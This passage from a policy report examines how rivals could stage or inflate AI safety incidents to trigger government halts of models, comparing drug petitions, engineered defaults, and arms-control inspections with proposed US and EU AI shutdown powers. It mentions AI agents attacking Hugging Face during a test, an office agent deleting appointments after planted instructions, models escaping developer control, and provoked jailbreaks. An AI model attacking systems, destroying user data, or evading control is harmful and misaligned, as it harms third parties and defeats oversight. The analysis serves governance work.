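This is an unusually clear case of a provoked incident. The missed payment was real, but GSO had paid for it, and everyone involved knew. GSO's plan depended on the definition of a failure to pay, which covered how much a company had failed to pay but not why. Solus's expert witness, a former head of ISDA, testified that the market needed a clear rule and that excluding engineered defaults would mean investigating a company's intent. In 2019 ISDA amended the definition so that a missed payment doesn't count if it neither results from nor causes a deterioration in the company's creditworthiness or financial condition. The new test still requires judgement, but about the company's finances, for which there is better evidence than for its motives.

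### Safety petitions against cheaper drugs

When the patent on a medicine expires, other companies can sell generic copies approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Anyone may file a *citizen petition* asking the FDA to delay or reject an approval, for example because a generic might be unsafe or work differently. The original manufacturer often knows the drug best and can raise real problems. It also loses the most from a generic and can gain hundreds of millions of dollars from a few months' delay, according to *Empirical Evidence of Drug Pricing Games (2017)*.

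Many petitions appear to have served this purpose. Original manufacturers filed 92% of the petitions aimed at pending approvals between 2011 and 2015, and the FDA rejected more than nine in ten, according to Policy & Medicine's *FDA Raises Issue of Citizen Petitions* (2016). Healthcare Brew's *Citizen petitions can curb generic drug competition, costing billions* (2023) cites an estimate by researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, that four "baseless" petitions cost society $1.9 billion, or about $475 million each. Rejection doesn't prove bad faith, since a company can be sincerely wrong. But a company that expected to lose could still profit from the delay while the FDA considered its petition. If a petition cost $1 million to prepare and a delay was worth $300 million, filing would be profitable on average whenever the chance of causing a delay was above one in 300.

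In 2007, Congress limited the use of petitions to delay drug approvals. Under section 505(q) of the drug law, a petition can't delay an approval unless the FDA decides that a delay is necessary to protect public health. The agency must answer within 150 days, down from the original 180. It may reject a petition that is mainly intended to cause delay and raises no valid scientific or regulatory issue. Petitioners must certify when they first learned of the problem, disclose unfavourable information they know about, and name anyone paying them to file. Requiring the date exposes companies that kept quiet about a danger until a competitor was about to win approval.

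The law only partly worked. The FDA complained that the law did not discourage petitions meant to cause delay. The deadline also forced staff to handle these petitions ahead of others that raised safety concerns. The agency adopted a regulation in 2016 to carry out the law (Brennan 2016, *FDA Declines PhRMA Changes, Offers Final Rule on Citizen Petitions*), and in 2019 it published guidance on how it would recognise a petition that might cause delay. The number of petitions then generally fell for a few years, and the FDA thought the guidance might have contributed. In December 2021 the agency concluded that one petition appeared to be mainly a delaying tactic and referred it to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law.

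### A short seller's warning about heart devices

In August 2016 the investment firm Muddy Waters published a report claiming that attackers could hack pacemakers and defibrillators made by St. Jude Medical, draining the batteries or making the devices pace the heart at a dangerous rate. Muddy Waters disclosed that it had sold St. Jude's shares short, which meant it would profit if their price fell, and predicted that the devices might face a recall or a halt in sales. The security company MedSec had done the research and would share in the profits. At the time, St. Jude was about to sell itself to Abbott for roughly $25 billion.

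The firms had not warned St. Jude before publishing. Muddy Waters argued that a warning would only give the company time to prepare its response, according to CenterWatch's *St. Jude cybersecurity vulnerabilities spark medical device hacking debate*. St. Jude's shares fell about 5% on the day of publication. The company sued in September, calling the report a scheme to manipulate its share price for profit, as Imprivata (2017) reported. Researchers at the University of Michigan repeated part of the work and found that error messages presented as evidence of a successful attack also appeared when the device was not properly plugged in.

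In January 2017 the FDA confirmed that the home transmitter, which relays data from the implant, had security flaws. St. Jude had already produced a fix. In its *ICS Medical Advisory*, CISA credited MedSec with finding one of the flaws and judged that exploiting it would take a highly skilled attacker. According to Fortune (2017), the FDA had no reports of harm to patients and advised patients to keep using the transmitter because its benefits outweighed the risks. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, noted that there had been no recall or halt in sales. The Abbott takeover went ahead.

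Carson Block, the founder of Muddy Waters, replied that St. Jude would not have fixed the flaws without public pressure and that larger problems remained, according to HIPAA Journal. The first claim can't be tested, but the second was partly right. In August 2017 the FDA approved a software update to protect about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States against unauthorised access, and treated it as a recall. So a complainant with an obvious financial interest had found a real danger, but made at least one weak claim about it and predicted consequences that mostly didn't follow.

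The FDA's December 2016 guidance encourages researchers to report flaws to the manufacturer or the agency first. The FDA had published a draft that January, so the guidance was not a response to Muddy Waters.

Short selling adds a motive that a rule on halts might overlook. Share prices can fall within hours, so a short seller may profit from an accusation even if the authority dismisses it a week later. Shortening a halt or narrowing its scope does little to deter short sellers. This motive matters more as AI developers prepare to sell shares to the public.

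### A chemical attack that Russia called staged

On 7 April 2018, during the Syrian government's offensive to retake the city of Douma, 43 people died in an apartment building after exposure to chlorine gas. Syria and Russia claimed that rebels and the White Helmets, a volunteer rescue group, had staged the attack with Western support to incriminate the Syrian army. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian government sites a week later. International inspectors did not collect their first samples from the scene until 21 April.

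The inspectors came from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning such weapons. At first they could say whether someone had used a chemical weapon but not who. In June 2018 the treaty's members voted to let the organisation identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, despite opposition from Syria and Russia, according to Al-Monitor (2023). The team created to do this published its findings on Douma in January 2023.

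The OPCW (2023) found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two chlorine cylinders on the city. "Reasonable grounds" is the usual standard of proof for international inquiries and is lower than the one for a criminal conviction. The team reviewed more than 19,000 files, 66 witness statements and data from 70 samples.

The team had also taken the staging claim seriously and split it into specific versions that would leave different traces. Rebels might have filmed actors pretending to be patients, brought in the bodies of people killed elsewhere, placed the cylinders by hand over existing holes, or spread bleach to imitate chlorine. Experts with no previous role in the case simulated almost 80,000 paths that a falling cylinder might have taken, and two outside institutions dropped real cylinders to test the results. Other specialists checked when and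 where the videos were filmed. The team found no concrete evidence for any version of the claim, and neither Syria nor Russia supplied any when asked.

Critics of the inspectors, including Robinson, point out that Russia brought witnesses to The Hague in April 2018 who said the hospital scenes were staged. They also ask why Syria would use chemical weapons in a battle it was winning. The strongest objection concerns the physical evidence. In an assessment leaked in 2019, Ian Henderson, an OPCW engineer, thought it more likely that people had placed the cylinders by hand. The 2023 team tested the same question with new experts and drop trials, and reached the opposite conclusion. The main weakness of its investigation was that Syria never let it visit the site. Syria also reported in 2021 that the two cylinders had been destroyed, although it had promised to keep them secure. It had said it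 was storing them to investigate who had used them, but it never shared the results with the inspectors.

Russia's foreign ministry called the team illegitimate and said it would not cooperate, according to EA WorldView. Its reply did not challenge the detailed findings. So the liar's dividend that Schiff and colleagues measured in politicians can persist after an official finding if the accused rejects both the investigators and their evidence.

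### How long exposure took

| Case | Form | Who judged the claim | Time until the truth came out | What brought it out | Rule that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown's animal killings, 1888 | Staged, in that he hid his backers | City officials and state legislators | 13 months | Stolen letters | None |
| Germ warfare in Korea, 1952 | Fabricated | A commission that the accusers had invited | 46 years | Copies of Soviet documents | None |
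| Hovnanian, 2018 | Provoked | A federal court | Known before the default | Lawyers' letters and press reports | Definition of a default, 2019 |
| Drug petitions | Often inflated | The FDA | Usually months | The FDA's own review | Law of 2007, regulation of 2016 |
| St. Jude, 2016 | True, perhaps inflated | The FDA and US cybersecurity officials | 4½ months | Regulators' investigation | None directly |
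| Douma, 2018 | Real attack called staged | The OPCW | 4 years and 9 months | Samples, simulations and drop trials | Inspectors' power to name the culprit, 2018 |

Incidents were exposed fastest when whoever judged them had technical staff and the evidence was still available. Finding out who organised an incident took longer than finding faults in it. Critics spotted the flaw in Brown's first experiment within days and the problems with the Korean insects within months, but only private letters and secret memoranda revealed the organisers. An authority investigating a staged AI incident would therefore need the contractor's emails and bank records as well as the model's logs.

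In the earlier example of a halt on sales, a rival has its full gain after 100 days, so even the 4½ months that regulators took over St. Jude would be too slow to stop it. Deterrence would then depend mostly on the penalty after exposure, which was usually light in these cases. Brown carried on with his campaign, and GSO settled with Solus. The Soviet ambassador who had helped with the Korean deception lost his post and his rank, but his superiors punished him during a power struggle, after the campaign had run for a year.

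All six cases became public, so they can't show how often such schemes succeed undetected. The undetected ones might typically have been smaller, with fewer people who could talk.

### How far the cases carry over to AI

The drug petitions are the most useful precedent because competitors complained to a regulator about safety. They show that a rule can be abused even when the regulator nearly always decides correctly. If an authority halted an AI model while it checked each complaint, a rival could gain from complaints that the authority later rejected. The 2007 law addresses this problem for drugs by letting approval continue while a petition is reviewed, unless public health requires a delay.

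That default suits generic drugs better than AI. A generic is a copy of a medicine that people have taken for years, so a mistaken approval usually does limited harm. An authority can't assume the harm will be limited when a model may have escaped its developer's control. A narrow jailbreak is closer to the generic drug case, because other models may already offer the same help. Requiring complainants to name their backers and say when they learned of the problem should work for both kinds of complaint. In June 2026, that requirement would have shown whether the five unnamed companies that called US officials about Fable 5 had tested the model themselves.

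The Hovnanian reform also applies in part to AI incidents, since it suggests asking whether an incident reveals a danger that would exist without the person who arranged it. If Larkfield's competitor paid a contractor to give the office agent misleading instructions, the deleted appointments might reveal little about how the agent behaves for honest customers. Similarly, Hovnanian's missed payment showed nothing about its finances, because it could have paid the interest. But a model that gives out attack code under pressure does have that weakness, so an authority couldn't dismiss a provoked jailbreak the way ISDA can now dismiss an engineered default.

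Both wartime cases depended on who controlled the evidence. In Korea the accusers controlled the sites and chose the investigators. In Douma the accused government kept the investigators out and reported that the main exhibits had been destroyed. An accused AI developer is in a similar position to Syria, because it holds the logs and the model. A national authority could do better than the OPCW if the law let it demand both and make the developer preserve them from the day of the complaint. An international body without those powers would depend on cooperation from the accused developer's government.

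AI investigators would have an advantage over the Douma team, which had to simulate and imitate a single event years later. They can often rerun the accused model thousands of times at little cost, provided that the developer has kept the exact version. But a forged transcript is far easier to produce than the false plague sites in Korea, which needed cultures, prisoners and the silence of several governments. Needham doubted that the sites were a hoax because he thought a hoax would involve too many people, which was a poor argument even in 1952 and would be a worse one for a screenshot that one person can make alone.

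## Legal powers to halt AI models and the proof they require

As of December 2026, the US government has used one power to take a frontier model off the market, and Congress is considering several more. How easily a rival could exploit each power depends on who can start the process, what proof the deciding official needs, how fast an order takes effect, what it covers and how it ends.

### Powers in force

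The June order against Fable 5 was probably an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department usually changes its export rules in public, but it can also write privately to a single company to tell it that certain exports now need a licence. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the requirement applies immediately, without the usual public comment period, and that the department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The department does not publish these letters, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

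The regulations allow the department to send a letter when it sees an "unacceptable risk" that, for example, a foreign military intelligence service will get hold of a product. Officials don't have to show that anything has gone wrong, hold a hearing or disclose their evidence. The export control statute also exempts these decisions from the law that companies ordinarily use to challenge regulators in court. A company can still argue that the letter violates the Constitution or goes beyond the department's powers.

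Export controls may not give the government the power to halt a model offered over the internet. Rozenshtein doubts that using a model this way counts as an export, because the weights stay on the developer's servers. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests existing law doesn't clearly cover it. But Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, and the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) suggests other companies may also find negotiation faster. A halt can therefore benefit a rival without any court deciding whether it was lawful.

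The EU's AI Act has a slower procedure for general-purpose models, which the European Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026. Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. A report doesn't halt a model by itself, but under Article 93 the Commission may tell a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater.

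Outsiders can also prompt the Commission to act. A panel of independent scientists can send it a reasoned alert, and a company that builds products on a model can file a reasoned complaint. Larkfield's competitor could qualify to complain by building a small product on Larkfield's model. However, the Commission can evaluate the model, and the developer normally has at least ten working days to respond, so a forgery would have to survive some scrutiny. The standard of proof is the weak point. The Commission can demand measures to reduce a risk only if its evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but for a withdrawal or recall, which is far more drastic, Article 93 requires only that the step be "necessary and appropriate".

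California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, but neither lets officials halt a model. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped the ban. A state can still ask a judge for an injunction, as California's attorney general did in November when he sued OpenAI.

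Under SB 53, a rival can report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, which accepts reports from the public as well as from developers. The state may pass these reports on to the federal government. A complainant could use a state report to make a federal complaint look better supported than it is.

California may go further. In November the state published recommendations that included a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and the governor-elect has said he will work on them with the legislature starting in January. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a blog post for risk managers, points out that summaries of the proposal don't specify what evidence would show an emergency exists.

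### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The bill would let the secretary of homeland security, acting through the cybersecurity agency CISA, order a company to suspend accounts, cut off users or shut down a model. The secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred, and the response would have to be proportionate.

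Some covered incidents involve serious harm, where the model's unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage. Others require no harm, such as a "loss-of-control scenario", which includes a model disobeying its developer or operator in a high-stakes context. If Larkfield's agent ran on a large enough model, the deleted hospital appointments could qualify, and the definition would not exclude an incident that somebody had arranged. The proportionality requirement would be Larkfield's main protection.

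The bill excludes anything that happens during red-teaming or "other structured testing". This would rule out most findings by researchers who are open about their testing, probably including Amazon's report on Fable 5. But a rival could avoid the exclusion by provoking a failure through an ordinary customer account and not mentioning the month of attempts behind it, because it would look like a customer who had stumbled on a dangerous fault.

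It might also exclude the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents during a structured test, the incident Lieu's office gave as the reason for the bill in *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). The government could reply that the test had effectively ended once the agents were attacking a real company. The bill's text is date-stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so the drafters may not have had such a case in mind.

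An order under this bill would have no expiry date. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could then go to a federal appeals court. On the earlier figures, where a rival gains one unit for every ten days of a halt and p is 0.3, forcing a halt is worthwhile for the rival if it lasts more than 50 days. An appeal could easily take longer than that.

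### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", even if no incident has occurred. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in certain kinds of incident, such as a cyberattack without human oversight. The risk is "imminent" if it is "present or impending". This condition is weaker than it sounds, because a risk can be present while the disaster is still some way off.

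The bill sets out the procedure in detail:

1. The secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days, show the developer all the information behind the order, and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it.
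3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. If the developer asks for a hearing immediately, it lapses within about 37 days.
4. A final order requires a written finding and lapses after 90 days. The secretary can renew it only by making a new finding.

Every order must also state what would end it. A forged complaint that failed at the hearing would give a rival at most 4.5 units, so the plan would lose a little money at p = 0.3. It would be profitable again if p rose above 0.33, which is quite possible because a provisional order needs only a preliminary determination. If the forgery survived the hearing and led to a final order, the halt could last 135 days, and the plan would be profitable with p as low as 0.11.

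The developer couldn't normally go to court until the final order. A judge in Washington could then set the order aside if it was "arbitrary" or "capricious", which mostly tests whether the secretary reasoned sensibly from the evidence. An order based on a skilful forgery might pass that test. The hearing is a better safeguard, because Larkfield would see the transcript and could compare it with its own logs.

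The largest developers would have to hire independent auditors, who must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary within 72 hours, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office. An auditor can lose its licence if a model it has verified proves unsafe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a fix. No equally specific penalty applies to an auditor that raises a false alarm in good faith. Auditors therefore have a reason to refer doubtful cases, which a rival could exploit by making sure alarming evidence reaches them.

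Trahan has since published a revised version, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. In the Transformer newsletter article *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe it as the least prescriptive of three serious bills and say it sets no binding federal safety standards.

### Licences, inspectors and judges

The other two bills in the comparison would also put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. A rival could then hold up a launch without an incident, just by raising enough doubt to delay approval, as drug manufacturers did with citizen petitions.

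The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they would have their own evidence about a model and wouldn't depend on whoever complained about it. The commerce secretary could also issue emergency orders to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", according to Jacobs' office in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). According to Hashim and colleagues, this power would take effect almost immediately, and most of the bill after 18 months. So for over a year, the secretary might be able to halt a model before the evaluators and standards that could expose a false complaint were in place.

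The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That would give honest victims a remedy, but someone who staged an incident could also sue for damages, so G would rise.

Anthropic's draft bill would be the hardest to exploit. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government would have to prove such a risk to a court. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report the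 risk, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. That is probably right, since an official can now stop a model by letter. Anthropic has an obvious interest in changing this, having been the target of such a letter, but its draft would still provide real protection against false alarms. It would also lead to more missed dangers, and Hashim has good reason to think it would allow too many.

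### The powers compared

None of the proposals is law. A dash means that the point doesn't apply or that summaries of the bill leave it open.

| Power | Who can start it | Who decides, on what proof | How fast | What it can stop | How it ends | If a report is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export control letter (in force) | Officials; anyone can tip them off | Commerce Department, if it sees an "unacceptable risk" | Immediately | Foreign access, and in June all access | When the department chooses | General law, plus a specific export offence |
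| EU AI Act (in force) | Commission, scientific panel or business customer | Commission, if "necessary and appropriate" | No deadline; developer normally heard first | Offering a model in the EU | No set date | Penalties for whistleblowers who knowingly lie |
| SB 53 (in force) | Developers and the public can report | Nobody can order a halt | – | Nothing | – | Developers may not mislead about their own models |
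| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developers report | Nobody can order a halt | – | Nothing | – | Developers may not mislead |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers report; officials can act alone | Homeland security secretary, after a covered incident | Immediately | Access to a model, or its operation | No expiry | General law only |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Auditors refer; officials can act alone | Commerce secretary, on a preliminary determination and then a written finding | Immediately, normally after notice | Training, release and internal use | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | Auditors may not misrepresent |
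| MONITOR Act | Developer seeks approval | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Before release | Release | Approval | – |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators | Commerce secretary, for "serious and immediate danger" | Emergency orders almost from the start | Release, or a dangerous model's operation | – | – |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators report | A court, on proof of an imminent catastrophic risk | As fast as the court | Release or use | – | – |

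The largest gap is in the export control power, which requires the least proof, has no set end, and is the only power officials have used against a frontier model. The July FRONTIER Act would close part of this gap by making its own procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But officials could still give a different reason, such as the one cited in the June letter, the danger that foreign military intelligence might use the models.

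Neither the Kill Switch Act nor the July FRONTIER Act requires the deciding official to find out how an incident came about. Under either act, a real incident that someone arranged could count as much as an accident. A complainant wouldn't have to say whether it competed with the accused developer, how many times it had tried to produce the incident, or who had paid for the work.

These two bills also give little weight to the comparison test. The FRONTIER Act doesn't count information that people can already get in similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". In June, Anthropic argued that GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could do what Fable had done, but both are foundation models, so this exclusion wouldn't have helped Anthropic. It might still have argued that Kimi's help was "publicly available", which matters elsewhere in the definition. The drafters may have worried that if every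 developer could defend itself by pointing to the others, none could be stopped.

By contrast, Maldonado argues in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, a commentary for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, that the government should have to show that a capability isn't already available from open-weight or foreign models before it restricts an American one. Otherwise, she says, users will move to models that no US authority can patch or switch off. Her rule would be much harder to exploit, because a rival would have to find something unique to its target. But it would prevent the government from acting first against one of several equally dangerous models. The government could largely avoid both problems if it used the comparison to choose a remedy, without letting it rule out a halt.

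### Fast orders and court orders

The strongest reason to let officials act alone is speed. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face over three days, and even the FRONTIER Act gives its court ten days just to set a timetable. Officials may also have evidence they can't reveal without exposing an intelligence source. And if a model might help someone release a pathogen, finding out whether it can is worth a week of lost sales.

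These arguments justify acting before a hearing, but not skipping the hearing. American judges can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without first hearing the other side, for up to 14 days. They also see secret evidence. Under US surveillance law, the attorney general can approve emergency wiretaps of suspected foreign agents without a court order but must apply to a special court within seven days. In the same way, Congress could let the government halt an AI model immediately but require it to justify the order to a judge within a week.

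On the figures above, a seven-day halt would give a rival only 0.7 units against an expected cost of 1.5, so the plan would lose money even if the complaint were certain to succeed. It would still lose money if half the rival's 10 units came in the first month, because a week would then be worth about 1.2. Such a short halt wouldn't deter a short seller, who might make a profit on the first day, and the calculation assumes that the judge would spot a false complaint. A judge who saw only the government's secret evidence might not, so someone with a security clearance would need to argue the developer's side.

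Written reasons help even when no one appeals. In June the government gave its evidence verbally, and Maldonado notes that the public accounts still conflict. Officials who have to write down what happened and how they know are more likely to notice that several complaints rely on the same test. She also argues that companies that cooperate and are open about vulnerabilities will disclose less if they suffer recalls. An arbitrary halt could therefore cause real dangers to be missed later, even if it was a response to a real danger.

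Procedural requirements can delay a halt, since a careful agency might wait until its written case was strong, and a developer with good lawyers could use every hearing to stall. The FRONTIER Act handles this fairly well by keeping the order in force during the hearing and any court case. But its 45-day period is longer than a false alarm should last, and longer than the 18 days the June order lasted.

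### Punishing someone who lies

Under section 1001 of the US criminal code, anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement to the federal government can go to prison for up to five years. The statement doesn't have to be in writing or under oath, so a lie told to a Treasury secretary by phone would count. Export control law also punishes false statements to officials, with a maximum of 20 years, but only those made in the course of an investigation or similar action, so it might not cover a tip that came before any investigation. A separate law punishes hoaxes about biological or chemical attacks.

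A US court can fine an offender up to twice what it gained from a crime. If Larkfield's competitor gained $100 million, it could be fined $200 million, well above the $125 million at which the plan stopped being profitable in the earlier example. But exposure might not lead to conviction, because prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the company knew its report was false. If only a quarter of exposed schemes ended in the full fine, the expected penalty after exposure would return to the original $50 million, and the plan's expected profit would again be $15 million.

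These laws work best against a fabricated incident, where the complaint is a lie. An inflated finding is often a matter of opinion, which is hard to prove false. A staged incident is even harder to fit under section 1001, because the statement "Larkfield's agent deleted a week of appointments" would be true. Paying the contractor to cause the deletion might break computer crime laws, but not disclosing the payment might not be a crime in itself. Section 1001 covers concealment, but in *United States v. Safavian* (2008) a federal appeals court overturned convictions for concealment because no law had required the defendant to disclose the information.

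That makes a disclosure rule valuable. If complainants had to state their commercial interests, who had paid them and how they had obtained the result, as people who petition the FDA about a drug already must, then failing to mention a paid contractor would be a false statement or an unlawful concealment. Prosecutors would have to prove only that the company had hidden the payment, which bank records can show. Congress could include such a rule in any of the bills by adding a paragraph. A rival determined to cheat would lie on the form, but that crime would be much easier to prove.

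The halted developer would find it hard to win damages under US competition law. The Noerr-Pennington doctrine protects companies' right to lobby the government against their competitors, even for selfish reasons. In 1993 the Supreme Court limited the exception for "sham" cases to claims that no reasonable person could expect to win and that the company brought to hurt a competitor through the process itself. Amazon's accurate report would have fallen far short of that test. Courts tend to tolerate lies less in formal proceedings than in lobbying, so a rival that lies probably runs more legal risk in a hearing like the FRONTIER Act's than in a phone call to a cabinet member.

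None of this does much to deter a foreign intelligence service, or an anonymous complainant whom nobody can identify.

### Protecting people who report honestly

Penalties could also deter people with true reports, particularly employees, who risk their jobs and gain little. SB 53 protects workers who manage the most serious safety risks if they have reasonable cause to believe that their employer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public, even if they turn out to be wrong. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that a federal discussion draft from June also included whistleblower protections.

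EU whistleblower rules, which now cover breaches of the AI Act, protect people who report something they learned through their work and had reasonable grounds to believe. They also require member states to penalise anyone who knowingly reports false information. A reporter who makes an honest mistake on reasonable grounds therefore stays protected, which suits an employee who has seen part of a problem and can't check the rest.

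Outside researchers face more legal risk. SB 53's protections don't cover them, and testing a company's product without permission can break its terms of service or, in some cases, the law. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main computer crime statute, but that policy would be easier to change than a law. Maldonado wants Congress to give academic and small-company researchers a legal safe harbour, modelled partly on CISA's system for reporting software flaws.

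A competitor's researchers could reasonably have the same protection, since Amazon's finding was true and worth reporting. In return, they should have to disclose the competitor's interest and the full record of attempts. An honest company can do this easily, but one that arranged the incident would expose itself.

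## Procedures for testing an accusation before and during a halt

When complainants must disclose their interests, an authority learns who wants a halt, but not whether the accusation is true. Someone has to investigate the accusation while the accused developer is losing customers or a dangerous model is still running. Arms control negotiators have faced a similar problem for decades, because a state that accuses another of cheating may be right, mistaken or looking for an excuse to send inspectors into a rival's factories.

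### Inspections on demand

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state. The inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) votes within 12 hours to stop it. To do so, three quarters of all its members, or 31 out of 41, must consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. The accused state may get only 12 hours' notice before the team arrives. It can protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, but it must give inspectors enough access to establish the facts. Afterwards the council considers whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection and, if so, whether it should pay some of the cost.

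The *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996) allows an inspection only if at least 30 of the 51 members of its council vote for it within 96 hours. The accuser must base its request on data from the treaty's monitoring stations or on technical intelligence, so testimony alone isn't enough. The accused state has up to 72 hours to explain itself. If the council rejects a request as frivolous or abusive, it can charge the accuser for the preparations, suspend its right to request inspections, or bar it from the council for a time.

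If a third of the members supported the accuser and the rest opposed it, the inspection would go ahead under the chemical treaty, because the roughly 27 members voting to stop it would be too few. Under the test ban treaty, the accuser would have 17 votes, 13 short of what it needs to get an inspection.

No state has ever used either power. In its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), the OPCW reported that no state had requested a challenge inspection since the chemical treaty took effect in 1997. The test ban treaty has never come into force because several of the 44 states that must ratify it first, including the United States and China, have not done so. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have demanded an inspection after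 Douma instead of bombing Syria. The Arms Control Association (2021) urged states to set a precedent by requesting an inspection.

States have preferred gentler methods. They have asked the OPCW for one-off missions in Syria, Ukraine, Britain and elsewhere. They also request clarification through its Executive Council, and the accused state has ten days to answer. According to the OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026), Chad, Benin and Mauritania had used this procedure to question Sudan, and five European states used it to question Russia in March 2026. Russia replied in eight days, and France wrote again in May, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). The procedure demands little of the accuser, but at first it produces only the accused state's own account.

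### Is abuse the smaller problem?

If states almost never accuse each other, a filter against abusive accusations may solve the wrong problem. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. They argue that challenge inspections go unused when a great power protects the suspect, so an AI treaty should not depend on a state's willingness to accuse. They would let unusual computing activity trigger inspections automatically. The OPCW lacks such a trigger, and its director-general told the council in October 2025 that allegations of chemical weapons use were growing but that his staff could not start an investigation themselves (*Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session*).

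For states, the argument is probably right. The chemical treaty's filter is too weak to explain 28 years without a request, since a request would have gone ahead unless 31 of the 41 members voted against it. States more likely held back because they worried about exposing their intelligence sources, offending the suspect's allies, or being embarrassed if inspectors found nothing. We can't tell from this record how much abuse there would be if inspections were common, but a stricter filter would not have led to more inspections.

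The argument is much weaker for companies. At least six of them contacted US officials about Fable 5 within about a day, and drug manufacturers kept filing petitions although the FDA rejected more than nine in ten. A halt can also bring a competitor money from the first day. A factory can usually keep working during an inspection, so a false accusation that leads only to an inspection gains the accuser little beyond embarrassing the accused and perhaps some intelligence. A filter therefore matters more for a national authority that takes complaints from companies than for a treaty under which states request inspections. If a treaty let an accusation lead directly to a halt, states would have a motive more like the companies'.

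Automatic triggers remove the accuser, and so the accuser's motive. But unusual computing activity may have an innocent cause, and it is better evidence that someone is training a large model than that a model has hurt anyone. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify an agreement to detect AI emergencies from computing activity, but might be able to after five years of serious effort. They were more confident that such an effort would make rules on data centres verifiable. Until states can verify emergency detection, unusual activity seems a good reason to inspect but poor grounds for a halt.

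A rival may also want an inspection in order to learn secrets. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how, in early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven. Each number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept, and inspections could serve espionage as well as reassurance. The two sides never agreed, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests. Daley expects the problem to be worse for AI, because checking how a data centre uses its chips can also reveal how a laboratory trains its models. A state that fears spying will share less, which makes its rival more suspicious and more eager to inspect.

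### Inspections in the draft AI treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, in the version on the website If Anyone Builds It, covers challenge inspections in *Article X*.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test ban treaty | Draft AI treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 31 of 41 can stop an inspection | 30 of 51 must approve one | A majority must approve one |
| Time to decide | 12 hours | 96 hours | Not set |
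| Access | At least 12 hours' notice of the team's arrival | Team arrives within 6 days | Within 24 hours |
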